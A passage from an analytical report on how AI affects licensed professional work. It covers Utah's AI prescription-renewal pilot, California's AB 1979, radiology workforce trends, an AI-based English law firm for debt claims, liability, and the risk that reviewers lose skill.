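The companies and the state reply that many patients can't easily see a doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Delay has risks too, since a patient who runs out of a clot-preventing drug while she waits for an appointment may have a stroke. Doctronic also says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time may be more careful than the process it replaces, and the board has described an ideal that clinicians often don't follow.

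The claims about money and lives are weaker. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulties in getting a prescription. But his 30 per cent includes people who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals don't help them.

Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and its custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. A year of the app and a custom-mixed cream would cost about $660. That may be more than one visit and an ordinary cream, though the patient avoids the wait.

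The board's objection is strongest for drugs that need regular blood tests and weakest for antihistamines. The state could test both sides' claims by sending the same invented patients, a few with hidden dangers, to Doctronic and to ordinary clinics, and counting how many of those dangers each caught.

### California's AB 1979

California's governor signed a different kind of law, AB 1979, on 30 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), bars health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed people. Renewing a prescription is presumably such a function, so a California clinic could copy the first stage of Utah's pilot but not the later ones. A software company that deals directly with patients might argue that it is none of these organisations, but the state's ordinary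 laws against unlicensed practice would still apply to it.

Where AI only informs a patient's care, the organisation must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The law does not specify how long the professional must spend, what she must read or how many cases she must examine. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the stricter April draft would have barred clinical decisions based solely on the AI's output and required the professional to exercise her judgement when she approved one. The board's second analysis shows that by July the bill required only that she keep the ability to do so.

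A doctor who approves 60 renewals in two minutes still has the ability to judge each one, even if she never uses it. The Medical Board could reply that a clinic that gives her so little time has not taken reasonable steps, much as the judge in the Cigna case refused to accept that pushing a button was a medical decision. But AB 1979 does not require a clinic to record how long its doctors spend or how often they disagree with the software, whereas Utah collects the rate of disagreement every month.

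## Whether the explaining and signing jobs will last

AB 1979 means Californian clinics will still need licensed professionals, but it doesn't specify how many. One doctor might oversee twenty decisions a day or two thousand, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone now training as a doctor.

Forecasters tend to treat three jobs in this work as one. A radiologist who uses software checks its output, explains the result to a patient or another doctor, and bears responsibility if it is wrong. But the same person doesn't always do all three. Cigna's medical directors signed denials that, according to former colleagues, nobody had checked. A phone company's adviser has to explain refusals that she neither checked nor decided. Radiology is a good test of what happens to all three jobs, because experts predicted its end a decade ago. English debt claims are another, because a regulator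 has licensed a law firm that does most of its work with AI.

### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. According to The New Republic, he added that "we've got plenty of radiologists already". The oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar forecast in 2017, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*. Deloitte's *Reconstructing work*, an essay from the same period, said that AI was already replacing doctors who interpret images.

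The figures since then point the other way:

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | Up 17.3% from 2014 to 2023 | Up 3.9% a year over five years |
| Workload | Caseloads up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 | Complex scans up 5.9% a year over five years |
| Unmet need | 7,469 job postings in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for over 60 days | 2,313 consultants short, or 32% |

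The American headcount comes from the American College of Radiology, and the other American figures come from *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The British figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which covers every department in the country. The Royal College campaigns for more posts and calculates the 32 per cent shortfall against its own estimate of how many doctors the country needs, so the growth rates are stronger evidence than the shortfall.

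American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a slightly older figure of $520,000, 48 per cent above the 2015 level. Prices rose by about a third over that time, so the real increase was perhaps a tenth.

Despite high demand, 38 per cent of British radiology departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share of the year before, because their hospitals were short of money.

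Forecasts of radiologist numbers mostly assume that these trends will continue. The American College of Radiology's research institute projects that the workforce will grow by 20.9 per cent by 2055 if radiologists keep leaving at the present rate, while the use of scans will grow by 17 to 25 per cent, depending on the type. The US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. A program that could safely read most scans alone would undermine both projections, so they are weak evidence about whether such a program will arrive.

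### Why radiologists are still busy

Hinton said in June 2026 that his forecast had been "way early". Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his two reasons. He hadn't expected cheaper readings to lead to so many more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and only interpreted images. The economist Gans, who heard the original speech, separates Hinton's prediction about the task from his advice to stop training people. Hinton knew a lot about image recognition, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work and how many scans doctors would order.

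A simpler explanation is that AI has not yet saved much work. Three-quarters of British radiology departments now use it, and 58 per cent use it to help interpret images. Of those, 13 per cent told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had reduced their workload, 15 per cent said it had increased it, and the rest said it had made no difference. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. Most of the studies that measured time reported savings, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they pooled the comparable ones. More than half of the 48 studies had actual or possible conflicts of interest.

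Most radiologists haven't faced effective automation, so the growth in radiology jobs is poor evidence that those jobs can survive it. Most of the products Mousa reviewed in 2025 looked for a single condition in one type of image, and some lost up to 20 percentage points of accuracy on scans from another hospital.

Demand could still grow enough to offset a real gain in productivity. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27 per cent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. These figures come from different countries, but together they show that the number of radiologists needed could rise or fall. With 60 per cent more scans, a 27 per cent productivity gain would require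 26 per cent more radiologists (1.60 ÷ 1.27 = 1.26), while a 98 per cent gain would require 19 per cent fewer.

AI's effect on radiologists' jobs also depends on how they spend their day. A 2012 study in three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the reading time, the same staff could handle about 22 per cent more scans, and demand in Britain would catch up in three and a half years at its current rate of growth. But a radiologist who reads from home for a remote reporting company may spend 90 per cent of her time on images. Halving that would allow 82 per cent more scans, enough to meet about ten years of growth in demand. About a tenth of British consultant radiologists now work mainly for such companies.

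Legal and insurance rules probably protect these jobs less now than they will if the software improves. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programmes, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final one. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and one sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Nobody has measured how many jobs these rules protect. But AI has also done little to reduce workloads in Britain, where the American payment rule doesn't apply, which suggests that the rule isn't the main reason for AI's small effect so far.

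Some hospital managers want to try working without such rules. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that he could immediately replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if the state allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he would let AI read scans first and have radiologists check only the abnormal results. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, answered that this would immediately harm and kill patients. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

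David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital group, supported Katz. He said that when the AI his hospitals use clears a woman who isn't at high risk of breast cancer, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. He later explained that he had meant only low-risk patients with essentially negative scans, according to *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post from the software company Rad AI.

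That error rate sounds tiny partly because cancer is rare. If 50 of 10,000 women had cancer, a program that cleared everyone would be wrong only 50 times. Three misses would be 6 per cent of those 50 cancers, and a larger share if fewer of the women had cancer. That might still be better than people do. In the Swedish screening trial, Sánchez reports, two radiologists reading without AI caught 73.8 per cent of cancers, counting those that appeared before the next screening round. It isn't clear whether Lubarsky's figure includes those later cancers.

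### An AI law firm with solicitors behind it

In May 2025 the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law. The firm, which then had five employees, helps small businesses and others recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. After a user uploads the invoice and contract, the software drafts letters for £2 each, prepares court documents and guides the user through each step.

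Garfield.Law's software doesn't propose case law, which removes the kind of error that ruined Steven Feldman's brief, and named solicitors remain accountable for its work, according to The Legal AI Index's *Garfield.Law*. The user must approve each step. Philip Young, a solicitor and the firm's co-founder, told Legal Futures at the launch that he was also reading every document in live claims, and that he planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*). Utah's pilots take a similar staged approach to review.

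In June 2026 Garfield claimed its first win in court. The county court in Wandsworth, London, awarded £7,000 to a freelancer after a hospitality business didn't pay her for HR work. The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) describes how she used Garfield's software to write to the business and then to start the claim. But lawyers still had a part in the case, since Garfield combines automated documents with human oversight and advocacy, according to Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case*.

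The firm says users have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000 for them in just over a year, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. That is about £830 per claim started. The figures don't show how many claims failed, how many debtors would have paid after an ordinary reminder, or how often a solicitor had to correct a document.

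Debt claims are unusually easy to explain. The client knows what work she did and when she invoiced for it, so she can check most of what the software writes and answer the judge's questions about it herself. A solicitor is the person to ask about the law, or about why the firm let the software draft the claim.

Garfield probably hasn't taken much work from other solicitors either. Claims on the platform start at around £30, and few people would pay a lawyer to recover that, especially since the winner of a small claim in England usually can't recover legal fees from the loser. As with scans, a lower price has brought in cases that nobody handled before. The effect on jobs would be different if the same methods worked for disputes over £50,000, which solicitors already handle.

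### What would end each job

People will stop checking every result wherever they decide that it isn't worth it. Reviewing takes time, and once a machine is accurate enough, a reviewer can add more mistakes than she removes. One British radiologist told the Royal College that AI slows down their reports on acute strokes, because the software is often wrong and the report then has to explain why. Parikh and Lexa say that some radiologists now routinely write down why they disagree with an AI finding. For now, then, imperfect software is creating some checking and explaining work, much of which would disappear if the software made fewer mistakes.

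The job of explaining could disappear even while people still check results, if clients are content to hear the reasons from a machine. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from an online forum where volunteer doctors answer the public. Health professionals who didn't know who wrote each answer preferred ChatGPT's to the doctor's in 79 per cent of their ratings, and also found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic. But the doctors were busy volunteers whose answers were about 50 words long, a quarter of the length of ChatGPT's, and the patients who asked the questions didn't rate the answers.

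Schneiders and colleagues found a similar result for legal advice in *Objection Overruled!* (2025). In three experiments with 288 members of the public, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), however, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed about 2,300 people medical answers labelled as the work of a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People rated the same answers as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor.

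These studies suggest that people often like a machine's explanation but trust it less when they know its source. That distrust may fade as people get used to asking chatbots about their health. The studies also tested written answers that had no real consequences for the participants. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand. She is surely right about some conversations, but few people want comforting when they read about a credit score. The letter about the unpaid €85 bill would be just as useful if software wrote it, as long as someone had tested the software and a customer with a receipt could reach a person.

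The employee who delivers an explanation does not have to be the expert who could defend it. A nurse with a good machine-written account of a scan might explain the scan to most patients better than a hurried radiologist would. She would need the radiologist only when a patient asked whether the result was right.

A company can pay for harm caused by its software. This weakens the argument that responsibility, the job people most often expect to last, will stay with professionals because a court can't punish software. Digital Diagnostics, for example, sells a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor, and it promises to compensate clinics for the program's misreadings. The promise covers only use that follows the FDA's label, so the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease and the photographs must be good. The company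 limited its risk by designing the program to reject blurred images and send those patients to a specialist.

In a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology, 41 per cent thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for a bad result from AI, and another 41 per cent thought the radiologist would share responsibility with the manufacturer. But if insurers could measure a program's errors well enough to price the risk, they would have less reason to exclude it from cover, and a hospital might then rely on the supplier's insurance instead of a doctor's signature.

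Money can't replace everything a professional's signature provides. A regulator can take away a doctor's licence, which gives her a personal reason to be careful, and a fine may not have the same effect on a large supplier. People in a dispute also need a witness. Charles Ranson's trouble in court began when he couldn't say what he had asked Copilot, and insurance couldn't have supplied the answer. Still, very few scans or loans end in a dispute, so a hospital or bank might need only a few people who can testify. Some signing jobs will remain because someone has to be liable, but one person can sign for thousands of decisions.

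### The Susskinds and David Autor

Richard and Daniel Susskind made the fullest case against the professions in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). They argue that professions are one solution to the problem that people need expert knowledge they don't have, and that society gave certain groups the exclusive right to supply this knowledge because there was no better way to share it. They expect machines to make professionals more efficient at first, and then to replace much of what they do by giving people the knowledge directly. In their view, a patient wants to be well, and seeing a doctor is a means to that.

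The Susskinds also reject the idea that a machine has to think like an expert to do an expert's work. That is an answer to anyone who thinks radiologists are safe because software can't reason about anatomy, but it doesn't cover all the work described in this report. A patient choosing between a biopsy and another scan in three months may not know which outcome she wants until somebody talks it through with her. A borrower who thinks the agency has mixed up her file wants someone with the authority to change it. The Susskinds could reply that a well-designed system might do both, though they accept that people may object on moral grounds to letting machines make some decisions.

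The economist David Autor is more hopeful about human work. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argues that AI could let people with less training make decisions now left to doctors and lawyers, much as nurse practitioners already diagnose and prescribe. He presents this as something society could choose, not as a forecast. Mousa and the economist Christoph Herpfer make a different case for radiologists. They argue that a job contains many tasks, and that automating one leaves more time for the others. Herpfer says this would not hold for an AI that could do all of them.

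Autor's argument is less comforting for the people who now hold these jobs. In *Expertise* (2025), he and Neil Thompson find that when technology removes the easier parts of an occupation, wages tend to rise and employment to fall, because the remaining work requires more skill. When it removes the expert parts, more people can do the job and wages tend to fall. If AI cleared the normal mammograms, fewer, better-paid radiologists might read the difficult ones. If it made the difficult diagnoses and left someone to approve them, the signing job would survive, but hospitals could give it to lower-paid staff and radiologists might not want it.

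### Fewer people at the start of the workflow

In Deloitte's *Reconstructing work*, people define the problem, machines help to find a solution, and people check that it is acceptable. In the essay's example, a client wants a happy retirement, but an automated investment adviser can't use that wish until someone has helped her turn it into a target income, a date and a level of risk.

Work at the start of a workflow therefore includes two different jobs. Designing and testing a system takes about the same effort whether it handles a thousand cases or a million, so it employs relatively few people. Finding out what each client wants takes time with every client, so it could employ many. But software can do some of this interviewing. Doctronic's chatbot asks patients about side effects, and g-AMIE took fuller histories than the clinicians in its study.

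Suppose a firm like Garfield's needs 40 minutes to read all the documents in one claim. At 600 claims a year, that is 400 hours, which one solicitor could manage alongside other work. At 60,000 claims, it is 40,000 hours, or about 24 solicitors working full time. If the firm checked only 5 per cent of those claims, it would need 2,000 hours, or a little over one solicitor. A few more people would test the software and decide which claims to sample. The work would have moved to the start of the workflow, where it would employ at most half as many people.

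Local testing, repeated after each major update, would raise the number again. The Royal College notes that consultants will need time for this testing. But if 150 hospital groups each spent 80 hours a year testing each of ten programs, the work would take only about 73 full-time people in total, compared with Britain's shortage of more than 2,300 radiologists.

In *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, the business scholars Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar go much further. They predict that AI will eventually replace every job, and that the last to go will be telling AI what people want. Even if they are right, that last job wouldn't preserve the professions, because everyone is an authority on what they want and needs no licence to say it.

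### Where competent reviewers will come from

A smaller number of reviewers would have to be very good, but using AI every day may make them worse. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres started using AI to find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 patients examined before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 examined after.

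The drop is larger than chance would easily explain, since the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way. The doctors were also experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed between them. Critics pointed out that the centres performed far more colonoscopies after they adopted the AI, and tired doctors may find fewer polyps. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. Sánchez calls the result a signal that needs testing, which seems right.

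The loss has to be weighed against what AI adds while it is in use. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A clinic that always uses the tool may well find more adenomas even if its doctors have become less skilled. The loss would matter most when the tool failed, and also for the argument that a doctor is there to catch what the software misses.

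People who learn the work with AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill. Parikh and Lexa note that radiologists use normal scans to teach trainees what normal anatomy looks like. If AI took over reading those scans, as Katz proposes, trainees would see mostly unusual ones. Deloitte's *Reconstructing work* describes pessimists who fear something similar across the professions, because graduates usually start with the routine tasks that machines take over first.

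The hiring figures for radiology don't show this yet. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology training posts in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. The main obstacle to offering more is a federal cap that predates the AI and has largely held the number of federally funded training places at the 1996 level, according to *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage*. In Britain, about four-fifths of the doctors who lead radiology departments say staff shortages are harming training, because consultants with too many scans to read have less time to teach. AI could help if it saved them time.

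Forecasts can also reduce the supply of reviewers. The young doctor who wrote in The New Republic knew several people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. Training a radiologist takes five or six years after medical school, so a hospital that stops training them because software looks promising can't quickly reverse the effect.

Hospitals could find out with fairly simple checks whether their own reviewers are losing skill. After the Polish centres adopted AI, doctors worked with or without it depending on the date of the examination. Any clinic could likewise keep some days free of AI, provided that this was safe for patients, and compare what its doctors found. A radiology department could ask trainees to report a set of old scans before they see the software's answers. Both checks would use up time that the software was supposed to save, so managers may not run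 them unless a rule or an insurer requires it.
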